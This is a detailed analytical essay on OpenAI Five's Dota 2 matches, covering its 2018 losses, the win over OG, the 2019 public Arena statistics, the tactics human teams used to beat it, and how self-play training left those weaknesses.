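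OpenAI Five still had a chance to do serious damage at 40 minutes. According to a viewer in gwern's discussion thread, it killed four of the five humans while all its own heroes were alive. Its heroes could have attacked the barracks in the middle lane together, but two of them chased the last human away from the base, leaving only three to attack. The two killed that player, but about ten seconds later the humans began to buy back into the game. The humans fought off the attack under their own tower and won less than six minutes later.

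Less than a week before The International, OpenAI made the game harder for its bot by changing the couriers. Each hero had previously had its own courier, which opponents couldn't kill. Now each team had only one, and opponents could kill it. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that the old couriers had delivered a constant supply of healing items, so heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. At the Benchmark, MoonMeander had seen a courier reach a dying hero with a healing item just in time. At The International, OpenAI Five also had to use line-ups chosen by a third party.

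Brockman mentioned both changes when The Outline asked why the results had been so different. OpenAI said it didn't think the courier was responsible for the losses. Team Secret's wins support this. OpenAI Five had drafted its own heroes and had five couriers in those games, so neither change can explain why it lost. The changes may still have made things worse in Vancouver, since OpenAI Five had trained with a single courier for only a few days by then.

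OpenAI also said that the bot had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20–35 minutes of both games. OpenAI presumably judged this by watching the games. Brockman said that the network's own estimate of its chances had become unreliable, probably because OpenAI had stopped training that part of the network.

Between the two matches, OpenAI reduced the bot's rewards for things like kills and gold, hoping that it would concentrate more on winning. One night was very little time for this to change its play. Berner and colleagues say that the team had also been changing the training settings in the last few days before the event, hoping for a sudden improvement, and that human intuition under time pressure was a bad way to choose those settings.

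### Eight more months of training

Three days after the second loss, OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory. OpenAI said that by the match against OG, the bot had used eight times as much computing power as it had at The International and had more than four times as much playing experience. The new version beat the 2018 version in 99.9% of games.

This figure shows a big improvement, but it doesn't show that the old weaknesses were gone. OpenAI noted that the newer version had an advantage, because both versions played on the 2019 release of Dota 2 and the older one had trained on an earlier release.

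The choice of opponent is a bigger problem. The 2018 version tended to take team fights, so it was unlikely to test whether its successor could beat a team that avoided them for half an hour. It also had no special skill with Fissure or invisible heroes. If both versions had the same weakness and neither exploited it, the newer one could win 999 games out of 1,000 without correcting it.

Between October 2018 and February 2019, OpenAI Five won all ten of its private games against three professional teams: Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance. Two of the games against Lithium lasted more than 48 minutes, and both used the line-ups from The International, so OpenAI Five could now win long games with heroes it hadn't drafted. Berner and colleagues say that it had learned to avoid fights and collect gold when it was behind, and to give more of its gold to its strongest heroes.

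### OG's plan

WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* says that OG built its first line-up around two weaknesses from the year before: trouble with early ambushes and with anything unpredictable. Topson played Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, in the middle lane, an unusual position for that hero. Ceb used Viper for creep cutting, killing enemy creeps behind the front line so that they never reached OG's buildings.

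Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* says this was probably just OG having fun rather than a serious plan. But N0tail, OG's captain, said after the match that the team had needed to split the bots up and exploit their flaws.

OG also picked Earthshaker in both games (Player.One, 2019). When they chose him first in the opening game, OpenAI Five's estimate of its chances of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. It had learned about Earthshaker mostly from games between copies of itself, which played him badly, so it probably underestimated what a professional could do with him. Riki's value was also uncertain, because humans play him very differently from the bots.

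For a while the plan seemed to work. About five minutes in, OG killed three heroes in quick succession, and OpenAI Five lowered its estimate of its chances. At 18 minutes, OG led 19 kills to 16, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019). Then OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered its five in the middle lane and announced that it had a 95% chance of winning. It kept winning close fights, often with heroes who were nearly dead, and OG lost. N0tail said he had thought OG had that game "for sure".

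OpenAI Five had used buybacks early in that game, which most human players would consider a waste of gold. Brockman tweeted during the match that humans in test games were always laughing at the buybacks and then losing.

In the second game, OG did not pick Riki or Viper again. OpenAI Five was ahead from the start, began destroying barracks at 17 minutes and won soon afterwards. The ambushes and creep cutting had kept the first game close, but two games are too few to tell whether OG had chosen the wrong weaknesses or needed more practice at exploiting them.

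N0tail thought OG could learn to beat OpenAI Five with practice. In an interview quoted in Irpan's blog post about the match, he said that OG would certainly win at least one game out of five, and that with 50 games they would start winning "very very reliably". He also thought OpenAI Five had flaws in how it handled vision, the part of the game that involves wards, fog and invisible heroes.

Irpan expected someone in the Arena to find a simple trick for beating OpenAI Five, as visitors had done with the 2017 bot. Many more people were about to play OpenAI Five, and he thought the number of players would matter more than their skill.

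## The 2019 Arena: how it was run and what the numbers show

OpenAI knew from 2017 that clever strategies could beat its one-on-one bot, but when it announced the Arena, it said it didn't know how far the same was true of OpenAI Five. The win over OG couldn't settle this. As Berner and colleagues point out, machine learning systems often behave poorly in unexpected situations, and one match against champions doesn't cover everything that a community of players might try. OpenAI opened the bot to the public to see whether creative play, or play unlike anything in its training, could beat it consistently.

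Over thousands of games, a strong team might win once just by having a good day. A team that won consistently, or a method that other teams could copy, would be better evidence of an exploit.

### How the Arena worked

The Arena opened at 6 pm Pacific time on Thursday 18 April 2019, and OpenAI planned to close it just before midnight on Sunday, 78 hours later. Players signed in with an account on Steam, Valve's online game store, and asked for a server. Each game needed 32 processor cores to run both Dota 2 and the bot. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, up to 1,583 people played at once, in 688 games, which would have needed about 22,000 cores.

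In competitive mode, five humans played against OpenAI Five. In cooperative mode, people played alongside the bots, although OpenAI had trained them only with copies of themselves as teammates. Statt's *Get destroyed by OpenAI’s masterful Dota 2 bots this weekend* describes one or more humans joining bots against a full team of bots, while Kotaku Australia describes a mix of humans and bots on each team. Either way, both sides had bots, so a win in this mode was not a human victory over OpenAI Five.

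The rules were essentially those of the OG match, with the same 17 heroes. According to Player.One, neither team could ban heroes, whereas professional teams normally forbid each other some picks during the draft. Players couldn't complete the excluded items, though they could buy the parts.

Before the OG match, OpenAI had tried training with pools of up to 25 heroes, but the new heroes only reached an MMR of about 5,000. That is better than roughly 95% of players but below professional level, so OpenAI left them out. It also dropped an eighteenth hero, Lich, because a new release of the game had changed his abilities.

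OpenAI's team answered questions on Reddit during the Arena weekend, in a discussion that gwern archived. One commenter calculated that 17 heroes allow 6,188 line-ups of five, while the full set of 117 allows 167,549,733. The Arena covered about 0.004% of the full game's line-ups, which the commenter thought too few for OpenAI to talk as if it had conquered Dota 2. The restriction also limited the search for weaknesses, since visitors could only try to surprise the bot with heroes it had practised with and against for months.

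### The same opponent every time

OpenAI Five didn't learn from its Arena games. David Farhi, one of its researchers, said in the Reddit discussion that the team had exported a frozen copy of the network a few days earlier. Training continued in the background, but the team didn't expect to load a newer version because the improvement would be too small to justify the technical risk. He added that human games would have had little effect on training anyway, since they would "get drowned out" by millions of games between bots.

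As in 2017, players could therefore reuse a winning method against an unchanged bot. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that teams did repeat what had worked. They shared what they learned on Reddit and Discord, an online chat service, and could watch other players' games live on the streaming site Twitch. A public leaderboard showed the results.

Even when a team repeated a method, the bot could respond differently to the same opening, because the network gave each possible action a probability and the program drew one at random according to those probabilities. To win repeatedly, a team needed a method that worked against most of these responses.

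### The competitive record

Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, and 29 teams won the other 42. One of those teams won ten games, 24% of the human wins, mostly by avoiding fights and attacking buildings.

The humans' success rate depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Human successes | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
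| All competitive games | 42 wins | 7,257 | 0.58% |
| Games played to the end | 42 wins | 4,117 | 1.0% |
| Teams that won at least once | 29 teams | 3,193 | 0.9% |
| Players who won at least once | 115 players | 15,019 | 0.8% |

The first row gives the well-known figure of 99.4% for OpenAI Five. The last row combines GamesBeat's count of winning players with WIN.gg's count of people who played in competitive mode.

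Most teams played only a few games, 2.3 on average, so they had little chance to work out what the bot did badly. The 7,257 games were therefore mostly first and second attempts by people new to OpenAI Five.

### Abandoned games

In 3,140 games, or 43% of the total, the human team left before the end. OpenAI counted all of these as wins for the bot, reasoning that people often quit when losing, while OpenAI Five always played on. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of these games probably ended for technical or personal reasons.

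Some Arena teams quit right after the draft, before either side had made a move, because they didn't like the line-ups. Professionals also concede lost games, and counting those as losses is normal, but games abandoned this early hardly test how the bot plays. Quitting and starting again may have been how some teams looked for a favourable draft.

OpenAI doesn't say how many teams quit this early, so a recount can't exclude only those games. Excluding all the abandoned games leaves 4,075 bot wins and 42 human wins, which raises the human share of wins from 0.58% to 1.0%. This probably overstates how well the humans did, because many of the teams that quit were already losing.

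The effect is small in either case. If humans had won the abandoned games at the same rate as the finished ones, they would have had 32 more wins, or 74 in all, and OpenAI Five would still have won 99% of its games.

### When the wins came

The first human win came in the 459th game, six hours and nine minutes after the Arena opened. According to ONE Esports, the winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. WIN.gg reports that after 1,000 games, only three teams had beaten the bot.

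If each of those teams had won once by then, humans won 0.3% of the first 1,000 games and 0.6% of the rest. That increase would fit with visitors learning from each other, but there were too few wins to be sure. Even if humans had a constant 0.58% chance of winning each game, there would have been a 7% chance of no human win in the first 458. A single team also had ten of the 42 wins, and without them the later rate would be under 0.5%.

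Player.One gives more details, apparently about the 42 games that humans won. The shortest lasted 26 minutes and 32 seconds, and the longest an hour and 11 minutes. So no team won in the first 20 minutes, although OpenAI Five had done so against Team Secret. In one game the bot killed 68 heroes and apparently still lost.

The humans won 27 games as Radiant, the team based in the bottom left corner of the map, and 15 as Dire, based in the top right. One of the bot's developers said on Reddit that Radiant won 55–56% of games when the bot played itself with random heroes. At that rate, about 23 of the 42 human wins would have come from Radiant. The difference between 23 and 27 could easily be chance, and the humans may not have played equally often on each side.

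### Who won

GamesBeat reports that 115 players won at least one competitive game and that their average MMR was 6,500. That average is within the range of the professionals who played the one-on-one bot in 2017. Of the 115 players, 63% held Immortal, the highest rank in Dota 2.

Irpan had expected the number of players to matter more than their skill. He also expected every professional team to try, since a win would bring publicity and a team that lost could keep quiet about it. The number of players may have helped, but the winners were highly skilled. If an easy trick had spread through the community, as happened in 2017, many more average players should have won.

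However, more than a third of the winners were below Immortal, and a few very high ratings could raise the average. The average also doesn't show how often other players with an MMR of 6,500 lost. When a Reddit user asked for win rates by team MMR, an OpenAI developer replied that the company had only the public data.

The teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, according to GamesBeat. If this figure covers all their games together, the 29 teams played about 175 games (42 wins divided by 0.24), or about six each, and lost about 133. The other 3,164 teams never won and played an average of 2.2 games each.

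The 24% figure covers only teams that beat OpenAI Five at least once. It leaves out equally good teams that lost every game, so it doesn't measure a good team's chance of winning. If two similar teams each played once and only one won, the calculation would include only the winner, with a perfect record. The winners' extra games are also hard to interpret, because playing more gave a team more chances to win and to learn, but coming close to winning also gave a team more reason to continue.

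### Conflicting figures

The sources disagree most about how many teams won. Berner and colleagues count 29, but Player.One and The Verge's *Feeble humans prove no match for OpenAI’s Dota 2 gods* give 22, which would be 0.7% of all teams.

The reported winning streaks mostly support the lower number. GamesBeat says that four teams won two games in a row, three won three, and one won ten. Even if these groups overlap as much as possible, the four teams must have won at least 10, 3, 3 and 2 games, or 18 in total. That leaves 24 of the 42 wins, but if 29 teams won, the other 25 would need at least 25. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that three teams won three in a row, besides the team that won ten, which doesn't fit 29 winning teams either. WIN.gg, however, mentions only two teams with streaks of three or more, which would fit 29.

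However, 115 people won, which is more than the 110 places in 22 teams of five. This suggests that there were more than 22 winning teams. Some teams may have changed a player between games, and the count of 29 may include each new line-up as a separate team. This would explain both the higher number of teams and the shorter list of streaks, but OpenAI doesn't say how it defined a team.

On either count, few teams won more than once. At least 24 teams won exactly once if there were 29 winning teams, and at least ten did if there were 22.

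There are also two totals for how many people took part in the Arena. OpenAI tweeted 30,937 on 22 April, the day after the event, but GamesBeat and the acknowledgements in Berner and colleagues' paper give 39,356, from 225 countries. WIN.gg reported 15,019 competitive players and 18,689 cooperative ones, which add up to 33,708. That sum fits the smaller total if about 2,800 people played both modes, but it is too low for the larger one.

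The playing time fits the larger player count better. OpenAI reported 10.7 years of play, which must be the players' hours added together, because if it were the combined length of the games, the average game would have lasted more than two hours. That comes to 2.4 hours each for 39,356 people, close to the two and a half that GamesBeat reports, or three hours each for 30,937. The two counts may have been made at different times or in different ways, but the bot's win rate doesn't depend on which is right.

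OpenAI's tweet gives the number of cooperative games as 35,466. ONE Esports has 34,466, probably because it mistyped a digit. GamesBeat's total for both modes is 42,729, and subtracting the 7,257 competitive games leaves 35,472, six more than OpenAI's figure.

The total of 42,729 games has caused more confusion than the typing error. GamesBeat mentions it just before saying that OpenAI Five won 4,075 games "for a victory rate of 99.4%". But 4,075 is the number of competitive games that the bot won without the humans quitting. That is less than 10% of 42,729, and 99.0% of the competitive games played to the end. The 99.4% rate includes abandoned games and excludes cooperative ones. It is also wrong to say that the bot won 99.4% of more than 40,000 games against humans, because that total includes the cooperative games.

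Other reports confuse games with teams or people. WIN.gg writes that 42 teams beat OpenAI Five and that it defeated 7,215 teams, but both figures are counts of games, and only 3,193 teams took part. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its games, which Engadget reported as beating 99.4% of "all challengers" and GamesBeat, in its headline, as beating 99.4% of players. Berner and colleagues also write once that the bot defeated 99.4% of human players, though they explain the figure correctly elsewhere in their paper.

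This mistake changes the number very little, because about 99.2% of competitive players and 99.1% of teams never won. These shares are close to the bot's win rate per game only because most teams played a few games and lost them all. If one team had found a reliable exploit and used it to win 500 games, the bot's win rate per game would have dropped to about 93%, while the share of players who had ever beaten it would hardly have changed.

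## How the winning Arena teams played

The team that won ten Arena games avoided fighting OpenAI Five and attacked its buildings. These details come from a single short article that ONE Esports published after the event. The article doesn't name the team, list its heroes or quote its members. Berner and colleagues count the human wins but don't discuss tactics.

The team combined split-pushing, creep cutting, invisibility and a fast attack on the Ancient. Human teams use all of these tactics against each other, and good players know how to counter each one.

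The ten wins apparently came in a row. A team with a 50% chance of winning each game would do that about once in 1,000 tries. A team would have to win 93% of its games to have a 50% chance of such a streak. So this team had almost certainly found something that worked most of the time.

### Taking buildings and avoiding fights

Split-pushing works because a team can win by destroying only six buildings, including the Ancient. Destroying one lane's three towers and the two tier 4 towers exposes the Ancient, and according to the Dota 2 Wiki, attackers can skip the barracks. The team never has to attack the other two lanes.

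The ten-win team attacked a lane while OpenAI Five was elsewhere, and left when the bots arrived. Players call this "ratting". Harsono writes in *Dota 2 Split Pushing Guide* that it can produce remarkable comebacks, but a team that does it badly can lose the game immediately. A player who attacks a tower alone is easy to kill, and leaves the other four outnumbered if a fight starts elsewhere.

A strong human team would usually send one hero back to kill the attacking creeps. The other four would stay together and threaten something so important that the split-pushing team had to fight to defend it.

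OpenAI Five seems to have been worse at dividing its heroes like this. It had learned to avoid fights when it was behind, but Berner and colleagues say it still relied heavily on big group fights, especially when it was well ahead. When all five bots gathered in one lane, the other two were undefended. paiN Gaming had already exploited such gaps in 2018.

The bots could also be drawn away from a building they were attacking. In the first game against OG, all five attacked the tier 2 tower in the middle lane. Just before it fell, a few of OG's heroes arrived to save it, and most of the bots chased them a fair distance away. The tower fell soon afterwards, but a team could use such a chase to gain time.

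The Arena's rules made split-pushing riskier than usual. Normally, a player can send illusions or summoned creatures to attack a lane while the hero stays safe. OpenAI had excluded Manta Style and Necronomicon, two items that make this possible, so players mostly had to risk their own heroes. OpenAI Five also moved its heroes around the map much more than human teams do, and a lone hero could meet several of them at any time.

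### Keeping creeps away from the base

While some of the humans were attacking the bots' buildings, OpenAI Five could attack the humans' buildings. The team responded by cutting the bots' creeps, so that the bots arrived without them and had to deal with backdoor protection.

Valve has changed this protection several times. Judging by the order of the changes in Dota 2 Wiki's version history, the protection reduced damage by 40% and restored 90 health a second in April 2019. It came back 15 seconds after the last enemy creep left. According to Dota 2 Wiki's *Ancient*, creeps switch it off within 900 units of a tier 2 tower (about three seconds' walk for a slow hero) and within 4,000 units of the Ancient (about 13 seconds' walk).

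Some rough numbers show how much difference the creeps made. Suppose that every hero hits once a second for 200 damage, which is plausible late in a game, and leave out spells. Heroes' attacks do half damage to buildings, and armour then blocks part of the rest. Esports Tales' *Dota 2 7.20 update* gives the formula that Valve introduced in late 2018, under which a building with armour $A$ blocks this share:

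$$\frac{0.052A}{0.9+0.048A}$$

A tier 3 tower had 14 armour in that patch, which blocks 46% of physical damage. It had 2,000 health, according to *Dota 2 Patch 7.20 general changes*. Each hero would therefore take about 54 health a second off the tower, and five heroes with creeps nearby would destroy it in under eight seconds.

Without creeps, each hero would remove only 32 health a second from the tower, which would regain 90. Five heroes would need 28 seconds to destroy it, and three would need about five minutes. Two heroes could never destroy it, because it would heal faster than they could damage it.

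ONE Esports says the bots could not break through the protection. By these numbers, that is true of one or two bots, but a full team could break through with enough time. The article doesn't say whether the bots kept hitting protected buildings, waited for more creeps or gave up.

Creep cutting couldn't save tier 1 towers in the same way, because they have no backdoor protection. A few creeps arriving on any lane could also switch off the whole base's protection, so the team had to watch all three lanes and step in wherever its own creeps weren't holding back the bots' creeps.

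A strong human team would respond by walking with its next wave to protect it, or by hunting the player killing the creeps, who is usually alone behind enemy lines. OG's Ceb cut creeps in the first game of the championship match and OG still lost, so this tactic alone wasn't enough to beat OpenAI Five.

Defenders can also deal with a wave after it arrives. Each team has a "glyph", a button that makes its buildings and creeps immune to damage for a few seconds. Hotspawn's *How to use Glyph of Fortification in Dota 2* advises defenders to save the glyph until the enemy wave is in range. The tower can then kill the creeps while it is immune, and the attackers have to wait for another wave. Nobody reported whether the ten-win team did this.

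### Getting away unseen

A player who splits off to attack a tower or kill creeps is an obvious target. If the bots had killed these players regularly, they would have had more heroes alive than the team for the next attack, and the team could not have kept avoiding fights. The team used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and leave before the bots could stop it.

According to the Dota 2 Wiki, towers automatically reveal invisible heroes within 700 units, and the Ancient does so within 900. An invisible player can therefore get close to a tower unnoticed but generally becomes visible while attacking it, so invisibility helps mainly when approaching and leaving.

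Slark, one of the 17 heroes in the Arena, has an ability called Shadow Dance that hides him for a few seconds, even from towers. Riki could also turn invisible, and other heroes could buy items that made them invisible. ONE Esports doesn't say which of these methods the team used.

Human teams can counter invisibility with cheap items, either wards that reveal invisible heroes or dust that does so for a short time. When they expect an invisible opponent, they usually keep one of these ready and save a stun for when the hero appears.

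According to ONE Esports, OpenAI Five had not yet learned to handle invisibility properly. This is the best supported part of the ONE Esports account. Players had noticed the same problem at the Benchmark in 2018, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman tweeted after the Arena that invisibility was among the many parts of the game the bot could still learn, so he probably didn't think the bot had mastered it.

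### Destroying the Ancient

Split-pushing can open a base, but the team still had to finish the game while OpenAI Five's heroes were alive. The team bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed the Ancient quickly once the tier 4 towers were gone. The bots didn't react fast enough to protect it.

Patch 7.20 gave the Ancient 4,500 health but only 13 armour, slightly less than a tier 3 tower's and much less than the 21 of a tier 4 tower. Four heroes attacking as in the earlier example would need about 21 seconds to destroy it, allowing for the 12 health it regenerates each second.

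Items that lower a building's armour shorten this further. WIN.gg's *This is how and when to base race in Dota 2* recommends two of them, Desolator and Assault Cuirass. If an item took off six points of armour, for example, the four heroes would need 17 seconds. The guide also recommends Helm of the Dominator, which the Arena's rules didn't allow.

The same guide describes a plan much like the one that beat OpenAI Five. In a base race, both teams attack each other's buildings and neither defends. The guide advises players to enter the enemy base unseen, wait until the enemy team approaches the players' base, and then attack. It even advises selling items to buy others that do more damage, because nothing earlier in the game matters any more.

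This plan often fails against humans because the defenders return to their base. A hero carrying a Town Portal Scroll can teleport to a friendly building in about three seconds, or a little longer if teammates have just teleported there. Defenders can also use the glyph, which lasted six seconds in April 2019, and dead heroes can buy back into the game.

OpenAI Five could teleport too. Its network had a separate output for choosing the destination, because OpenAI had found that teleporting was too rare for a shared output to learn it well. So the bots could get home in time, but apparently didn't teleport soon enough. ONE Esports doesn't say whether they came back late, came back in too small a group or stayed away.

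### An illustration

The following sequence is invented, and no source records a game that went exactly like this. It uses the building values of patch 7.20 and the same assumption as before, that each hero hits once a second for 200 damage. It ignores spells, special items and the damage that the towers do. The table shows how many seconds each group would need to get through a base:

| Target | Four humans with creeps | Five bots without creeps | Five bots with creeps |
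|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 tower | 9 | 28 | 7 |
| Both tier 4 towers | 25 | 110 | 20 |
| Ancient | 21 | 69 | 17 |
| Total | 55 | 207 | 44 |

Half an hour into a game, both teams have lost the outer towers in one lane. All five bots are attacking in the middle, and one human is behind them, killing their creeps. The other four humans are in the top lane with a creep wave. The creeps in the bottom lane are fighting far from either base.

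- **30:00.** The bots reach the humans' tier 3 tower. No creep has come near the base for 15 seconds, so the tower is protected. The four humans reach the bots' tier 3 tower at the same moment, and their creeps switch off the protection of the whole base.
- **30:09.** The bots' tower falls. The humans' tower has lost about a third of its health.
- **30:15.** The four humans have walked to the tier 4 towers and start attacking them.
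- **30:28.** The bots destroy the humans' tier 3 tower and move on to the tier 4 towers.
- **30:30.** The humans' next wave reaches the bots' base. The previous wave had to survive there for about 15 seconds, because the protection would otherwise have returned before this one arrived.
- **30:40.** Both of the bots' tier 4 towers are gone and the Ancient is exposed.
- **31:01.** The Ancient falls. The bots are halfway through their first tier 4 tower and would have needed another two and a half minutes to win.

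With a creep wave beside them, the bots would have destroyed the humans' Ancient at about 30:50 and won the race by 11 seconds. Because one human killed the bots' creeps, the other four could ignore the attack on their own base.

A good human team in the bots' position would have teleported home at 30:00 or soon after instead of racing, and several heroes would have arrived before the tier 3 tower fell. The four humans would then have faced five opponents in the enemy base while their teammate was on the other side of the map.

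### Alpha Red's win

Alpha Red, the first team to beat OpenAI Five in the Arena, seems to have played quite differently. ONE Esports reports that the game lasted 45 minutes and that Alpha Red had 34 kills to the bots' 24.

Alpha Red got 34 kills, almost enough to kill the whole enemy team seven times. A team that avoids fights normally finishes with few kills, and often with fewer than its opponents, as paiN did when it won in 2018. Alpha Red and its opponents together averaged a kill every 47 seconds. That is a lot of fighting, though less than in the first 18 minutes of OG's opening game, which averaged a kill every 31 seconds.

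The score therefore suggests that Alpha Red fought OpenAI Five in a fairly conventional way and won more fights than it lost. It doesn't show what kind of fights these were. Alpha Red may have ambushed single bots, or got many of its kills in the last few minutes, when it was already winning. It may also have split-pushed between fights, which the kill score wouldn't show.

ONE Esports also mentions "allegations of cheating from the human players' side". This probably means that someone accused Alpha Red of cheating, though it could also mean that the humans made the accusation. The article doesn't say who made it, what the alleged cheating was or whether anyone investigated.

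OpenAI apparently let the result stand. GamesBeat still included it in the figures it published after the event, without mentioning cheating. But the allegation is unresolved, so the game is weak evidence that a professional team could beat OpenAI Five by fighting it.

### How players shared their findings

ONE Esports describes Reddit threads and Discord servers devoted to beating OpenAI Five. Brockman told GamesBeat that the Dota community had "teamed up, cataloging every weakness". Some players streamed their games on Twitch, YouTube and Facebook, according to WIN.gg.

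GamesBeat reports that 486,000 Twitch users watched Arena games, for an average of seven minutes each. Every human win lasted at least 26 minutes, so few viewers can have watched one from start to finish. The most dedicated players learned about the bot by playing it, and one person spent nearly 30 of the Arena's 78 hours in games against it.

Knowing the method was probably much easier than carrying it out. In 2017, a visitor who had heard about creep pulling could try it alone. A team copying the ten-win method in 2019 needed five players who could divide up the map, watch several lanes of creeps and attack the base together at the right moment. One mistake could lead to a group fight, which OpenAI Five was very good at.

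It isn't known when the ten-win team played its games. It may have taken its ideas from Reddit and Discord, or worked them out itself before other players heard about them. Human wins stayed rare after the first 1,000 games, so if a description of the method spread during the weekend, few teams made it work.

Accounts of the other repeat winners give even less detail. WIN.gg wrote that the teams with streaks of three and ten wins "seemed to figure out the best strategy", which implies that both found the same one. But the article didn't say what the strategy was or describe the three-win team's games. That team may also have split-pushed, or it may have fought better than most.

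## Why training left these openings

Berner and colleagues count OpenAI Five's 42 Arena losses but don't explain them. During the event, a developer posting as nadipity opened a question-and-answer thread on Reddit, where someone asked how OpenAI would analyse the lost games. A colleague, suchenzang, replied that the team would watch them and see if anything looked unusual. Explanations of the losses therefore rest mostly on inference from how OpenAI trained its bots, along with some remarks from the developers and experiments they ran for other reasons.

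Four features of the training could have left the bots vulnerable. They practised only against copies of themselves, scripts made some of their decisions, their inputs left out parts of the game, and they may not have looked far enough ahead.

### Opponents that all played alike

Self-play adjusts a policy only in response to what happens in its training games. If no copy of the bot ever leads the creeps out of their lane, the bot never loses a tower that way and never learns to defend against it. This could explain why creep pulling worked in 2017 and why OpenAI Five coped badly in 2019 with a team that split-pushed, cut creeps and avoided fights. OpenAI wrote before the Arena that its training process "focuses exclusively on beating other bots".

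The early Magic Wand is the best evidence for this cause. The one-on-one bot misjudged a fight because no copy of it had ever bought the item so early, and it handled wands well after OpenAI added them to its training games. This is close to an experiment, although the bot also got two days of other practice in between. OpenAI never reported a similar test with creep pulling. It blamed the visitors' exploits on situations unlike those the bot had seen, a well-informed opinion that doesn't prove the cause. The explanation is an inference for the Arena tactics, because OpenAI hasn't published how often copies of OpenAI Five split-pushed against each other.

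In training, OpenAI Five faced opponents that avoided some fights when they were behind, but it had probably never faced one that avoided fights all game, even when level or ahead.

One person in nadipity's thread, who had watched games that humans won, thought the bots only reacted to what they could see. For example, if a human hero kept attacking the top lane, the bots didn't set a trap there. In reply, suchenzang said that OpenAI Five had learned to counter the strategies it developed during training. If so, it may have had no good answer to strategies that never came up in training.

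Another developer, posting as FakePsyho, thought that playing only against itself had distorted the bot's judgement. In his view, it greatly underrated how well an attack by all five heroes would work against humans, presumably because its copies defended against such attacks better than people do. Conversely, if the copies were bad at attacking an empty lane, OpenAI Five would have learned that leaving a lane empty was safer than it really is.

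### Why the copies might not find these tactics

Self-play can in principle produce any tactic that the rules and the bot's controls allow. But Berner and colleagues point out that a bot is unlikely to discover a skill that takes a long, specific series of actions if any departure from the series leaves it worse off. Creep pulling fits this description because a bot that leads away one wave gives up the gold from those creeps, and gains little unless it keeps pulling waves for several minutes.

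Split-pushing is hard to learn for a similar reason. If one hero leaves a fight to attack a tower, its teammates fight four against five and will often lose. The plan works much better when the whole team changes its behaviour at once.

Grouping up, by contrast, brings quick rewards. When OpenAI Five's heroes all walked down one lane early in training, they earned more in the short term but lost the gold and experience available in the other lanes. Berner and colleagues call this a local minimum, meaning a way of playing that small changes only make worse, even though a very different one would be better. If both teams in a training game play this way, neither attacks the lanes the other has left empty. The Wire noted that the five heroes still seemed reluctant to split up at The International in 2018.

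A Reddit user asked the developers how training, which changes a network in small steps, could get it from attacking as five to split-pushing. One of them, suchenzang, answered that nobody could measure how far apart the two strategies were inside the network, so the change wasn't necessarily a big leap. Switching between strategies that look very different to a person might take only small changes to the parameters.

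OpenAI's bots did learn other behaviors that had an initial downside. FakePsyho was surprised at how easily OpenAI Five learned to move heroes between lanes early in the game, which immediately loses reward. OpenAI reports that a bot for two-against-two games learned to block its own creeps without a special reward for it, after a team member left it training during a holiday. Given these cases, it is risky to assume that self-play could never have found split-pushing.

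OpenAI also gave its bots a small reward for varying their choices, called an "entropy bonus", but cut its weight from 0.01 to 0.001 as training went on. The bots therefore experimented least when they were skilled enough to carry out a complicated plan.

Games against past versions didn't solve this problem because those versions came from the same training run and could only bring back strategies it had already produced. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league where some agents learned specifically to beat certain others. An agent of that kind might have revealed that OpenAI Five left lanes undefended, but OpenAI Five never trained against one.

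### What random variation could not supply

OpenAI varied the heroes, items and starting conditions to prepare its bots for human players, but the bots still trained against copies of themselves. Varying the speed of the one-on-one bot's opponents gave it practice against fast heroes, though not necessarily against a player who bought two cheap items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, and chased it from the first minute. This may be why that strategy beat the bot.

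The random items had a drawback that Berner and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI had chosen its standard item lists carefully, so a team with randomly altered lists was likely to play worse. The bot therefore tended to see unusual items used by weaker opponents, whereas a human who buys an unusual item usually has a plan for it.

One of the variations, the lane rule, did affect where heroes went. It took away 0.15 reward for each second a hero spent in the wrong lane, so seven seconds there lost slightly more reward than dying. But the rule stopped applying at a random point in each game, and the heroes could then group up. The rule probably gave the bots more practice at holding separate lanes early on than at stopping a split-push half an hour later.

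The later test that found little benefit from the rule covered only early training and measured skill against other bots, so it can't show whether the rule helped against humans who split-pushed.

Human games could have supplied the missing tactics. By August 2017, OpenAI had downloaded 5.8 million games between experts, or about 500 years of Dota at 45 minutes a game, but OpenAI Five trained on none of them. They would have added only about 1% to its 45,000 years of self-play, so OpenAI would have had to give them extra weight. GamesBeat reports that the Arena produced only 10.7 years of play, as much as OpenAI Five generated in 12 minutes of training. This fits OpenAI's average of 250 years a day if each of a team's five heroes counts separately.

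### Decisions that training could not change

After the Arena, Greg Brockman tweeted that "scripted components are a clear weakness that won't change with training", according to ONE Esports. If a script buys the wrong item, self-play can teach the network to play as well as it can with that item, but not to buy a different one.

Scripted item buying might help explain why invisibility worked so well. Scripts, not OpenAI Five's network, chose when to buy the wards and dust that reveal invisible heroes. The script for consumables stopped buying them at some point in the game, but Berner and colleagues don't say when, or which items it covered. If it covered dust and these wards, the bots may have run out of them late in the game. The shortest human win in the Arena took more than 26 minutes, so the cut-off could have mattered.

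Brockman apparently saw it differently. In the same remarks, he called the scripts "just a handicap" and gave invisibility as an example of something the bot could still learn. He may have meant that, whatever items it had, the network could learn to guess where an invisible hero was going or to keep its own heroes out of danger.

The scripts also seem to have caused some of the bots' strange use of wards. suchenzang suggested that the bots sometimes put four wards in the same spot to make room for more valuable items. nadipity explained that a script bought the wards and that heroes often used up unwanted deliveries at once, especially when they had no free slots. A team that wastes its wards sees less of the map, so opponents can reach a tower unnoticed more easily. But FakePsyho was fairly sure the bots had placed wards much better at the Benchmark in 2018 and called the subject a mystery,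 so the scripts may be only part of the reason.

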